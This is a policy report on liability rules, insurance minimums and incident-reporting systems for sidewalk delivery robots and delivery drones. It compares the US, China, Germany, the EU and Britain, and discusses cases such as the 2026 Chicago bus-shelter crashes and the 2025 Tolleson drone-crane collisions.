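State laws on sidewalk robots commonly require $100,000 of liability coverage. Virginia, Florida, New Hampshire, Texas and Utah all use that figure. A 2026 bill before the Kentucky General Assembly would do the same and bar local governments from adding other requirements.

The laws differ in what the $100,000 has to cover. The Code of Virginia, Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) and New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* require it for damage from the "combined operations" of all the robots under a company's control. The Texas Transportation Code's *Insurance* (2019) requires it for damage from "the operation of the device", which seems to mean $100,000 for each robot. A survey of state laws, *US States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices*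 (2020), lists the minimum as $100,000 per claim, but the wording in Virginia, Florida and New Hampshire does not guarantee that much for each claim.

A company with 500 robots in Virginia could therefore meet the requirement with $100,000 of cover, or $200 per robot. If one serious injury used up a $100,000 yearly limit, anyone injured later that year would have to rely on the company's own money. The company can owe more than the minimum, but a start-up that has run out of cash cannot pay the rest.

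Insurance of $100,000 would cover Jonas's stitches many times over, but probably not an older person's broken hip, with surgery, months of care and lost wages. The amount does not rise with the robot's weight. Virginia allows robots of 227 kg, more than six times as heavy as Starship's, with the same $100,000 of coverage.

Los Angeles requires much more insurance. LADOT asks for at least $1 million of general liability cover per occurrence, $1 million of automobile insurance and a $1 million umbrella policy, which pays when the others run out. The city must approve any share of losses that the company plans to cover itself. San Francisco Public Works (2025) also requires $1 million each of general and automobile cover per occurrence, for a permit that allows only three robots.

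Los Angeles also requires the company to indemnify the city, which means paying the city's legal costs and any damages, for nearly every claim connected with the robots. This includes claims that a badly placed robot broke disability law and claims about the city's decision to grant the permit. The only exception is harm caused solely by the city's own wilful misconduct. The indemnity protects taxpayers but does not directly benefit pedestrians.

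Another indemnity makes evidence harder to obtain. If Los Angeles protects a company's trade secrets by refusing a request under California's public records law, the company must pay the city's costs of defending the refusal, so the city risks little by withholding the records. The company can end the dispute by confirming in writing that the records contain no trade secrets or personal data.

Finally, the company must post a bond of $100 per vehicle, or $50,000 for a fleet of 500, payable to the city without condition. The city charges a maintenance labourer's hourly rate plus storage to move a badly parked robot, so the bond is a reasonable size for clearing abandoned robots after a bankruptcy. It is not meant to compensate anyone who is hurt.

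Other transport pilots have set higher minimums. In 2019 Chicago required $5 million of insurance per occurrence from companies that wanted to rent out shared scooters under an emerging business permit, the type of permit it later used for robots. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026) reports that 38 states address liability cover for full-size driverless cars and that none requires more than $10 million. Virginia's cities could not require the Los Angeles or Chicago amounts because the state bars local insurance rules for robots.

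### The same fall in China

If Jonas had stumbled over a delivery vehicle in a Chinese city, his claim would have depended on whether the law counted the machine as a motor vehicle. When a motor vehicle injures a pedestrian, Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law requires its compulsory insurer to pay first, up to fixed limits. If the pedestrian did nothing wrong, the party responsible for the vehicle pays the rest, even if the driver made no mistake. That party pays less if the pedestrian was partly to blame, and at most 10% of the rest if the pedestrian was at fault and the driver was not. Only pedestrians who deliberately cause the collision get nothing.

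Beijing classes its small delivery vehicles as non-motor vehicles, so this part of Article 76 does not apply when one collides with a pedestrian. The ordinary rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code applies instead, and it generally requires the injured person to prove fault. Someone hit by a delivery vehicle weighing up to 950 kg when loaded is therefore in the same legal position as someone hit by a bicycle.

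It is less clear whether Article 76 covers the larger vans, because cities such as Shenzhen treat them as "functional unmanned vehicles" and not as ordinary motor vehicles. A court would have to decide. When deciding who pays, Chinese courts have often treated electric bicycles that exceed the national speed and weight limits as motor vehicles, and there is a stronger argument for treating a one-ton van that travels at 45 km/h the same way.

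An injured person can also bring a product defect claim against either the producer or the seller under Articles 1202 and 1203 of the Civil Code. Whichever of them pays can recover the money from the one responsible for the defect. The claimant has to show that the product was defective but does not have to prove carelessness.

Under some local laws, an injured person doesn't have to work out which company in the supply chain was to blame. Shenzhen's 2022 law on automated cars makes the owner or manager pay if a fully driverless car is responsible for an accident, and lets them recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused it. In Shanghai's Pudong district, the company operating a driverless car pays first and can then pursue the software developer or equipment supplier. Both rules cover automated cars, so they may not bind a company whose vans run on a city code. They also apply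 only after somebody has decided that the vehicle was responsible.

Yu and colleagues treat insurance and liability as two of the main difficulties in writing Beijing's law on automated cars. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law settles neither for delivery vans and leaves both to separate measures. Those measures could extend Article 76 to every driverless van above a certain weight or speed.

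Claimants in China have an advantage with evidence because the company is not the only one with a record of what happened. Traffic police investigate road accidents and issue a written finding on responsibility, which courts normally rely on. Shenzhen also receives operating data from the vans there.

Beijing also requires far more insurance than Virginia. Its minimum of 3 million yuan applies to each vehicle, so a company with ten must carry 30 million yuan (over $4 million) of cover in total. In Virginia the same company would need only $100,000 for its whole fleet.

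### The same fall in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it extends the rules to AI and other software and widens the damage that people can claim for, including psychological harm. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May in the *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026).

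The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops or makes a product for its own use. A company that builds and operates its own robots therefore cannot avoid liability by saying that it never sold one, as it could in Illinois.

The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes new rights of access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions, which a court accepts unless the defendant disproves them. If somebody in Jonas's position made a plausible case, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as video and logs. If the company refused, the court would presume that the robot was defective. The court could also presume a defect if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the defect was at least likely.

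Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but their parliaments have been slow. In September, Baird (2026) counted three that had finished and twelve more that had draft legislation. Germany's bill had its first reading on 4 March and was due to take effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026).

One private party generally cannot enforce a directive against another until a country has turned it into national law. If a country does this late, an injured person there would have to rely on the older rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

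Robots already on the streets also mostly remain under the 1985 directive, which governs products that reached the market earlier, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Two identical robots on the same pavement could therefore fall under different rules, although a major software update may legally turn an old robot into a new product. Britain is not bound by the new directive and keeps its 1987 act, which follows the 1985 directive.

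Even the new rules cover only defective products. If someone trips over a robot that behaved as the public could reasonably expect, the manufacturer is not liable under them. German traffic law goes further for motor vehicles. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries that arise from its operation, except in events such as natural disasters, and the injured person need not prove fault or a defect.

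Section 8 exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, which would seem to include every pavement robot. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles removed this exemption for vehicles that meet its definition of an autonomous motor vehicle, but only while they are driving themselves. The definition requires technical equipment designed for road vehicles, which a robot running under a special exemption may not have. Someone who fell over a robot without that equipment would have to prove carelessness or a defect, as in Chicago.

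EU law does not require motor insurance for the slowest robots. Its compulsory insurance rules cover vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, and those over 25 kg that can exceed 14 km/h. Starship's walking-pace robot falls outside both groups, but DoorDash's much faster Dot would be covered. Any insurance requirement for robots outside these groups has to come from national law or the terms of the local permission.

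### Injuries from delivery drones

In both China and Germany, people on the ground have stronger rights against drone companies than against operators of ground vehicles. Under Article 1238 of the Chinese Civil Code, the operator of a civil aircraft is liable for the harm it causes unless the injured person caused it intentionally. German aviation law also makes the keeper of an aircraft liable without fault. The traditional reason for this stricter treatment is that a person under a falling parcel can do nothing to avoid it.

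China's interim drone regulations also require liability insurance for all commercial flights, whatever the drone weighs. In the EU, Regulation 785/2004 sets the minimum cover for aircraft under 500 kg at 750,000 special drawing rights (about $1 million) per accident. This requirement applies to a 6 kg delivery drone but not to a 35 kg pavement robot.

In the United States, a minority of states hold aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, while most require proof of negligence. Federal rules require drone companies that operate as air carriers to have accident insurance.

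### Who bears the loss when nobody was at fault

The table shows who would pay if the pedestrian fell even though the robot was well designed, its operator was alert and the pedestrian was careful.

| Machine | What the injured person must prove, besides the injury | Who bears the loss if there was no fault or defect |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement robot in Chicago | Carelessness or a defective product | The injured person |
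| Delivery vehicle classed as non-motor in Beijing | Carelessness or a defective product | The injured person |
| Motor vehicle in China | That the vehicle was involved | The vehicle's side and its insurer |
| Pavement robot outside Germany's strict liability rule | Carelessness or a defective product | The injured person |
| Motor vehicle in Germany | That the vehicle's operation caused the injury | The keeper and its insurer |
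| Delivery drone in China or Germany | That the drone caused the injury | The operator or keeper |

In theory, strict liability makes companies only a little more careful than negligence does. American judges sometimes use a formula under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the harm (L). Suppose a softer flagpole would prevent one $10,000 injury a year for every 1,000 robots, saving $10 per robot. If the pole costs $5 per robot a year, a company that leaves it off is negligent. If it costs $20, the company is not negligent and the injured person bears the $10,000. Under strict liability the company would pay the $10,000, but it still would not buy the $20 pole, because paying for injuries is cheaper.

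Strict liability changes how many robots a company runs and where. Suppose each delivery on a crowded street earns the company 20 cents but causes an average of 30 cents in injuries, even with every sensible precaution. Under a fault rule, the company keeps delivering there because pedestrians bear the cost of the injuries. Under strict liability, it would lose 10 cents per delivery and leave that street. Without strict liability, the city would have to find such streets itself and close them to robots.

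Strict liability is also cheaper to use because the claimant does not have to prove fault. Someone with $3,000 of medical bills cannot sensibly pay an engineer to examine navigation software. Companies could still dispute the injury itself, as Serve's remark about "no visible marks" shows, but video makes those disputes fairly cheap to resolve.

One advantage of a fault rule is that courts have to examine what the company did, which can bring problems to light. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the few known problems with robots have emerged only through lawsuits and reports that residents collected. A company that pays every claim may reveal less. But most negligence claims end in private settlements, so lawsuits are a poor substitute for a public record of incidents.

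In its comments on Germany's product liability bill, the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, drew attention to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. The burden would be heavier for a small robot company than for a carmaker, because a single large claim could exceed the company's annual revenue. Insurance spreads that risk, but insurers need injury and mileage data to set a fair premium, and few such data exist for robots.

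The most serious objection to making robot companies pay for every injury is that American drivers generally pay only when they are at fault, so some deliveries might go back to cars, which cause far worse injuries. Germany has the opposite imbalance, because the keeper of a car is liable without fault and the keeper of a slow robot may not be. A legislature that wants companies to choose the safer machine should put cars and robots under the same rule.

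Strict liability is the better common rule for injuries to pedestrians, with compensation reduced when the pedestrian was careless. The company chooses the route, keeps the recordings and can insure the whole fleet, while a blind pedestrian cannot take more care to avoid a silent robot. Where lawmakers keep the fault rule, they could still help people like Jonas at little cost by setting the insurance minimum per occurrence instead of per fleet, and by requiring companies to keep the video of any reported injury and give the injured person a copy.

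## How incidents with ground robots are recorded

In April 2026 a delivery robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington from behind at a Philadelphia junction, then kept moving toward her. She had only a scratch but wanted to report the malfunction. Reporting it took about ten phone calls and half a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). She tried Uber, the robot's maker Avride, and several state and city offices. A state consumer bureau sent her to the parking authority, which does not regulate the robots, and a 311 dispatcher suggested a police report.

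Pennsylvania requires companies to report incidents to the state transport department, PennDOT, within 24 hours. Avride had reported this one, the first that the state had officially recorded. Residents can also email the department, but none of the offices she called seems to have told her so.

### Six tests of a reporting system

These questions help to compare the systems:

1. Who must report? Companies may not notice an incident or may play it down, while residents often don't know where to complain.
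2. What triggers a report? It may be an injury, any collision, or something as minor as a blocked kerb ramp.
3. How fast must the report arrive? A regulator that hears within a day can still ask for the video and stop a faulty fleet.
4. Does the company also report exposure, such as miles travelled?
5. Can the public see the records?
6. Has a regulator changed a rule or permit because of what it learned?

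### Chicago's reports, complaints and petition

Companies in Chicago's delivery robot pilot must report injuries, and the city's licensing and transport departments also review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts, so the council will need evidence about the robots before then.

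Neither department appears to have published an official count of incidents. The nearest thing is a Chicago Tribune article, republished by Government Technology, which says the two companies reported just a handful of safety incidents in 2025 while covering nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk. The incidents included a Coco robot that workers recovered from a canal in July and three Serve robots that somebody flipped over in December, one of them in the middle of a delivery.

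Since December 2025, Chicago residents have been able to report problems with robots under a dedicated 311 category. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) describes 311 as the city's main channel for non-emergency requests and complaints. Residents can use the category to report blocked pavements that a company would never count as safety incidents, but only if they know it exists.

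The largest public collection of complaints comes from a petition whose form has a field for describing incidents. Josh Robertson, a resident of Chicago's North Side, started it to pause the pilot until the city releases its safety and accessibility findings and holds a public hearing. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* reported more than 350 submissions by 8 December 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported more than 1,000 by early May 2026. The early responses came mostly from the North Side but covered 30 zip codes, CBS News reported. The most common complaint was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing, and some people described collisions.

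A handful of official incidents and 350 petition entries can both be accurate for roughly the same year because they count different things. A company that reports injuries has no reason to list a robot that made someone with a walker wait. The petition is biased toward overcounting, since people who dislike the robots are more likely to fill in the form, nobody verifies the entries, and two people may describe the same event. Its entries are good evidence that obstruction is the main complaint, but a poor measure of how often it happens.

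The city could compare the two lists to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose 311 had reports of 400 robot incidents, the petition listed 1,000, and 100 appeared in both. The petition would have included a quarter of the incidents reported to 311, which suggests about 4,000 incidents in all (400 × 1,000 ÷ 100). If petitioners are especially likely to call 311, the true total would be higher.

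Chicago does poorly on the sixth test. Its clearest decision against the robots came from the 1st Ward, where Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let either company expand. He relied on a survey, not incident data. WBEZ Chicago reported that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with the plan.

### Two bus shelters and a crowd of robots

Delivery robots from Serve and Coco each crashed through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, but news outlets disagree about the dates. Popular Science puts Serve's crash on 23 March, and ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026) puts Coco's on 23 March too. The GRASP Lab's dates, 22 March for Serve and 24 March for Coco, are the best supported. A nearby business owner with security footage of Serve's crash dated it to Sunday the 22nd, and Coco confirmed that its own crash happened on Tuesday the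 24th.

Sources also disagree about when the crashes happened. The GRASP Lab page puts Serve's at about 4 p.m. and Coco's at about 8.30 a.m., but other reports put Serve's in the morning and Coco's at about 4 p.m., so the page has probably swapped them. Both companies blamed poor visibility, but no official public report gives the times needed to check the light.

Serve's robot drove almost halfway past the shelter before it veered into the glass, according to Popular Science. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said that each sensor has gaps that another sensor usually covers, but this time all three failed at once.

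That explanation depends on whether the sensors fail for separate reasons. If each of three sensors independently misses a pane of glass once in 100 encounters, all three miss it together once in a million. If none of them can detect clean glass in dull light, they will all fail whenever a robot meets it. Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, suspected that the changing light and the reflection off the glass were to blame. He noted that dirt and snow make shelters easier to detect in winter, and that rain can make the glass transparent again. This suggests a shared cause, which could make other robots fail on the same spring day.

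Serve's decision to slow its robots near bus shelters is consistent with a shared cause, since the robots can slow down there without detecting the glass. Coco told its remote operators never to drive through a shelter, however clear the way looks. The companies made these changes themselves. The city departments said they were in contact with both firms to "better understand the circumstances", and Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what works. He has a point, but the city has apparently not published what it learned, so other cities with glass shelters have to rely on press reports.

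On 31 August a runner in Lincoln Park filmed several Coco robots bunched together on the pavement. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported Coco's explanation that an error had made them all reroute at the same time as they left their station for the day. Coco apologised. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) described residents' frustration about blocked pavements. No injury or collision was reported, so the incident might not have been covered by a rule that requires only injuries to be recorded. It was still worth recording because one error had affected several robots at once.

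### What one crash in a million miles means

After the March crash, Coco said that its robots had never before hit a structure like a bus shelter in more than one million miles of deliveries. One crash is too few to estimate the true rate reliably, so it may not be close to one per million miles.

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a million miles follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ crashes per million miles, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^−λ. A 95% interval leaves out rates that would make the observed result too surprising:

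- At the lower limit, there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more crashes. Solving 1 − e^−λ = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 0.03.
- At the upper limit, there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. Solving e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 5.6.

The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles. A rival with three such crashes in a million miles would have a range of about 0.6 to 8.8. The two ranges overlap so much that a city could not tell which company was safer.

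Suppose one company's robots crash once per million miles on average and another's crash twice. Each company would need to drive about 7.85 × (1 + 2) ÷ (2 − 1)² ≈ 24 million miles for a city to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level. That would take centuries at the 30,000 miles that both companies together covered in Chicago in 2025. If the city counted events 100 times as common, each company would need only about 240,000 miles. A city that records blocked ramps and light contact can therefore compare companies much sooner than one that records only injuries. Companies may not define a blocked ramp in the same way, so the city would have to define it for them.

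The rate also depends heavily on which events are counted. If "a handful" of Chicago incidents in 2025 means five, the rate is about 170 per million miles, with an interval of 54 to 389. Coco's figure is far lower mainly because it counts only collisions with a particular kind of structure. Its one million miles also cover all of Coco's cities, and most of those miles cannot have been in Chicago.

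The calculation assumes that incidents are independent. The August cluster shows how this assumption can fail, since a single error might cause ten incidents in one morning after a year without any. In that case, the interval understates the uncertainty.

### Los Angeles collects the miles and keeps them private

Los Angeles receives much better exposure data. Before putting a robot on the street, a company must register it through the Mobility Data Specification, a standard format that companies' and cities' computers use to exchange vehicle data. The company must keep its feed available to the city's transport department at all hours.

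LADOT also requires companies to report how many deliveries each robot makes, and the time, distance and route of each delivery. They must describe any collision between a robot and "any form of traffic or property". The department could therefore calculate collisions per mile for each neighbourhood, which is barely possible with Chicago's public figures.

Los Angeles's collision rule is wider than Chicago's injury rule. CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* describes a crash between a Coco robot and an ambulance carrying a patient. A second ambulance had to take the patient the rest of the way. An injury rule would miss this crash and the delay to the patient, but the Los Angeles rule covers the crash. However, the 2021 rules set no deadline for collision reports and do not list blocked ramps or pavements among the incidents companies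 must report.

Los Angeles learns about robots blocking sidewalks mainly through complaints to its 311 service, MyLA311. The robot company must close these complaints itself, which prompts it to move stuck robots but also lets it decide when a complaint is resolved. The city could check these decisions by asking a sample of complainants whether they agree.

Los Angeles treats data about individual robots as confidential and withholds them from public records requests. The police need a court order or similar legal process to see them. Some secrecy is justified because a list of routes and times could reveal where customers live and what they order, but totals of miles and collisions by neighbourhood would not reveal this. *Coco delivery robot reports (Mayor's Office)* (Koebler, 2023) is a request for incident reports on Coco's robots under the state's public records law, which would be unnecessary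 if officials published the reports.

The District of Columbia Code's *Reporting requirements* (2023) lists almost the same items as the Los Angeles rules but is stricter, forbidding the city to disclose any of the records to a third party, even in response to a freedom of information request.

LADOT does not appear to have used its power to change the speed limit in response to collision and injury data.

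### Why the federal crash order misses sidewalk robots

The national crash-reporting system for automated vehicles in the United States does not cover sidewalk robots. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to vehicles that companies develop or make primarily for use on public roads. An NHTSA spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a slow robot that travels mostly on sidewalks is not a motor vehicle under the agency's statute.

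The order also binds only the companies on its attached list, which includes the delivery vehicle makers Nuro and Clevon but not Serve, Coco, Starship or DoorDash, whose Dot robot can use roads. Avride is listed because it also develops self-driving cars. If one of those cars hits a pedestrian while driving itself, Avride must tell the agency within five days. The order did not cover its sidewalk robot's contact with Gordon-Washington.

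Apart from its reach, the order has features that cities could copy:

- It defines a crash as physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A company cannot wait until it has verified the claim.
- Its clock starts when the company hears of a crash from any source, including the news or a complaint.
- A death, a hospital visit or any strike of a pedestrian or cyclist requires a report within five days. Many crashes that only damage property go into a monthly report.
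- The agency makes most of the report public, although companies can ask it to withhold the narrative.
- Late or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Under these rules, a road vehicle that drove itself into a bus shelter on 22 March would have required a report by 15 April.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not collect exposure data, such as miles travelled. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it is not designed for normalised comparisons. The agency kept the order unchanged in May after considering 14 comments, and it refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. This approach is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, since a single report can be enough to start an investigation, but a city deciding how many robots to allow needs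 a rate. NHTSA has also stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had no crashes, so it is harder to tell a company that had none from one that forgot to report.

### Beijing and Britain

Companies in Beijing must report interruptions to automated driving every quarter. These interruptions are a useful early warning because they can happen long before anybody is hurt, but a quarter is a long time to leave a fault in place. The traffic police investigate road accidents separately, so the official record does not depend only on the companies.

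Beijing also has the clearest link between incidents and permits, since a district must withdraw a company's notice if the company's vehicle shares the blame for a serious accident. This gives companies a reason to classify interruptions as harmless. Without published reports, outsiders cannot check how companies classify them or whether any district has ever withdrawn a notice under this rule.

Britain has no national rule specifically requiring incidents with pavement robots to be reported. Councils can ask for reports in their agreements with companies, but each would have to decide to do so separately. The police record road collisions that injure people, including those on pavements, in STATS19, a national dataset that the government publishes. It is unclear whether officers would count a pavement robot as a vehicle, and STATS19 does not cover near misses or blocked ramps. The trials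 that ministers are planning are a chance to require the same report from every town, which would be much harder once each council has its own form.

Germany already requires more for driverless motor vehicles. Under its 2021 law, a vehicle's keeper must store data on accidents and near misses and give them to the federal motor transport authority on request. The rule suits vans but probably does not cover most pavement robots.

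### Public AI incident databases

Two public databases collect news about harm from AI systems, including delivery robots. People submit and edit the entries in the AI Incident Database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers and classifies news automatically. Both databases cover cities where no regulator publishes incident records, and researchers can use them to find similar cases in different countries.

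Incident records can appear late and rely on few sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) records Serve's bus shelter crash, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026) records Coco's. An editor created both entries on 4 July, more than three months after the crashes, and each relies on one local news report. The Serve entry cites an article about the company's apology advertisement, although it does include the company's explanation of the sensor failure.

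Some entries in the OECD's monitor are inaccurate. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* combines two crashes into one entry, so counting entries understates the number of incidents. The summary in OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but the machine-written explanation beneath it describes the case as involving humanoid robots and causing no harm.

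The cyclist in the OECD monitor's entry may not have been in Los Angeles. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) reports that Conor Shannon of Jersey City suffered a head injury and a broken shoulder when a delivery robot drove into him. The injuries are similar, but nothing confirms that the two accounts describe the same man. If they do, the monitor lists the wrong city and probably the wrong companies, since it names Serve and Coco and the Jersey City robot was Avride's. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official view.

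Even perfect databases of this kind would depend on what journalists cover. Glass exploding over a robot makes a good video, so it is more likely to be reported than a wheelchair user waiting behind one. The databases are useful for learning what kinds of incident can happen, but their totals cannot show whether robots are becoming safer.

### Ranking the systems

The table ranks the official systems from strongest to weakest by how well they would let a regulator find a problem and act on it.

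| System | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Exposure | Public | Effect on rules or permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order (road vehicles only) | Listed companies | Injury, contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, much property damage | Five days, or monthly for lesser crashes | No | Mostly | Reports have informed investigations |
| Los Angeles | Companies; residents through 311 | Any collision with traffic or property | None stated | Distance and route of each delivery | No | None known |
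| Pennsylvania | Companies; residents by email | Incidents, including light contact | 24 hours | None known | No published list known | None known |
| Chicago | Companies; residents through 311 | Injuries, plus monthly reports | Monthly reports | Miles | No official count; some figures in the press | None known |
| Beijing | Companies; police | Interruptions and accidents | Quarterly reports | Operating reports | No | A serious accident can end permission |
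| Britain | Police | Injuries, if a robot counts as a vehicle | None for robots | No | Yes, for collisions that the police record | Trials planned |

The federal order ranks first because its reporting is fast, mostly public and hard to evade, but it does not cover sidewalk robots. Los Angeles ranks highest among the systems that do, because it already collects data on both collisions and miles travelled and could publish a collision rate without changing its rules. It would rank below Chicago if the ranking considered only what residents can find out.

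Pennsylvania's 24-hour rule produced a report of a single scratch, which is strong evidence that a low reporting threshold can work. Pennsylvania ranks below Los Angeles because, without mileage data, the state cannot tell whether a second report means more danger or just more robots. Chicago ranks slightly above Beijing because its 311 category records obstructions and its robot mileage has been made public at least once. Beijing has the stronger penalty, so a reader who cares most about enforcement could reasonably reverse the two.

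Chicago could improve its incident reporting fastest, because its departments already receive monthly reports and 311 complaints. Before the council decides on the pilot, the departments could publish miles, injuries, collisions and obstruction complaints for each company and ward. The council could then compare the wards where robots cause trouble with those where they don't, and set the fleet limits accordingly.

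## How incidents with delivery drones are recorded

Delivery drone incidents are reported through a system built for aircraft with people on board. When two Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona in October 2025, federal investigators published parts of the flight data, timed to the second. After the 2026 bus shelter crashes involving sidewalk robots in Chicago, by contrast, residents had to rely mostly on the companies' explanations. But many smaller drone incidents never enter the aviation system, because its main thresholds for reporting are serious injury and damage to certified aircraft.

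### Why aviation records near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send NASA accounts of mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes the names before adding reports to a public database. The FAA generally does not fine people or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

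Near misses, like blocked ramps on the ground, are useful mainly because they are common. Suppose a company makes 1,000 delivery flights a day, one flight in 1,000 loses its radio link, and one lost link in 500 ends in a crash. The company would lose a link about once a day and have a crash about once every 500 days. If a software update doubled the number of lost links, a month's reports would include about 60 instead of 30, an increase that would rarely happen by chance. Detecting the change from crash counts alone would take decades.

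Near-miss records can only help predict crashes that those kinds of near misses contribute to. For example, a regulator could count every lost control link and still learn nothing about the risk of drones hitting cranes.

### What American drone operators must report

Under Part 107, the remote pilot has ten calendar days to report a flight that seriously injures anyone, makes anyone lose consciousness or damages property other than the drone, according to eCFR's *§ 107.9 Safety event reporting*. Property damage counts only if the repair cost and the property's value both exceed $500.

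Most delivery companies fly beyond the operator's sight under Part 135, so the Part 107 duty does not apply to those flights. The companies' duties come from airline rules, the terms of their exemptions and the rules of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes, but it cannot write aviation rules or fine anybody.

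The NTSB defines a drone accident as an event in which a person dies or suffers a serious injury, or in which a drone with an airworthiness certificate or approval suffers substantial damage. The event must happen between when somebody activates the system for flight and when they deactivate it at the end of the mission, according to FAA's *Other Information and Best Practices*. Serious injuries include most broken bones and any injury that keeps somebody in hospital for more than 48 hours. Until 2022, the damage test applied only to drones of at least 300 lb (136 kg), which would have excluded Amazon's 83 lb MK30.

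AUVSI, a drone industry association, wanted the NTSB to exclude damage that designers expect when deciding what counts as an accident. It argued in DroneLife that manufacturers build some drones to break apart on impact to protect the people they hit, and that a drone landing by parachute in high wind may suffer "substantial damage" while working as intended. That is a fair reason not to call every such landing an accident, but a regulator would still want to know how often drones need their parachutes.

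The FAA collects reports of smaller failures from companies in some of its partnership programmes. The form in the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports* lists 13 kinds of anomaly and a catch-all category. The anomalies include landing outside the planned area, a parachute that fails to open, and losing the control link for long enough to trigger the drone's programmed response. If one person was flying several drones, the form has a field for how many lost their link, which matters because a single fault can bring down many drones at once.

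Companies fill in the form only for flights with an anomaly, so the reports contain no exposure data, such as the total number of flights. The form also mostly covers malfunctions. If Amazon's staff found a crane on a route drones had used all morning, the company might have no reason to file a report, because nothing had malfunctioned.

The FAA promises not to use the anomaly data to punish operators, but it makes no such promise about Part 107 reports. The FAA's *sUAS Part 107 Safety Event Reporting System* (2026) lists investigating possible violations as one use of these reports, alongside writing rules and improving safety advice. The agency needs to enforce its rules, but this gives a pilot who is unsure whether a broken fence will cost $480 or $520 to repair a reason to choose the lower figure, which is below the $500 reporting threshold.

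### Two drones and a crane in Tolleson

Tolleson, a suburb of Phoenix, had had Amazon drone deliveries for almost a year when two MK30s hit the same crane on 1 October 2025. The times below come from the NTSB's accounts, which the blog post Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a job site about 1.25 miles (2 km) from Amazon's depot |
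| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and see no obstruction |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 9:47 | The first drone leaves the depot |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves the depot |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned routes twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane could stand on a route for about five hours before the next scan. The crane in this incident had been up for nearly two hours. The drones were flying at about 200 feet (61 m), and the operator estimated that the crane reached 197.3 feet. American builders generally have to notify the FAA only of structures taller than 200 feet, so Amazon could not have counted on an official notice either.

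The second collision seems to have been easier to prevent than the first. The first drone's data stopped at 9:49:03, and the second drone left more than seven minutes later, at 9:56:25. If Amazon had closed the route as soon as a drone on it stopped sending data, the second drone would have stayed on the ground. The NTSB does not explain in its accounts why the second drone took off.

The crane operator felt the first drone hit, stopped work and was assessing the strike when the second drone hit. Emergency crews responded to a report of the collision and found a battery fire. The NTSB's accounts do not identify who reported the collision or show when Amazon notified the government. Tolleson police had received no earlier report of a drone collision since the service began in November 2024, according to DroneXL's *Amazon drone disaster two Prime Air drones slam into crane* (2025).

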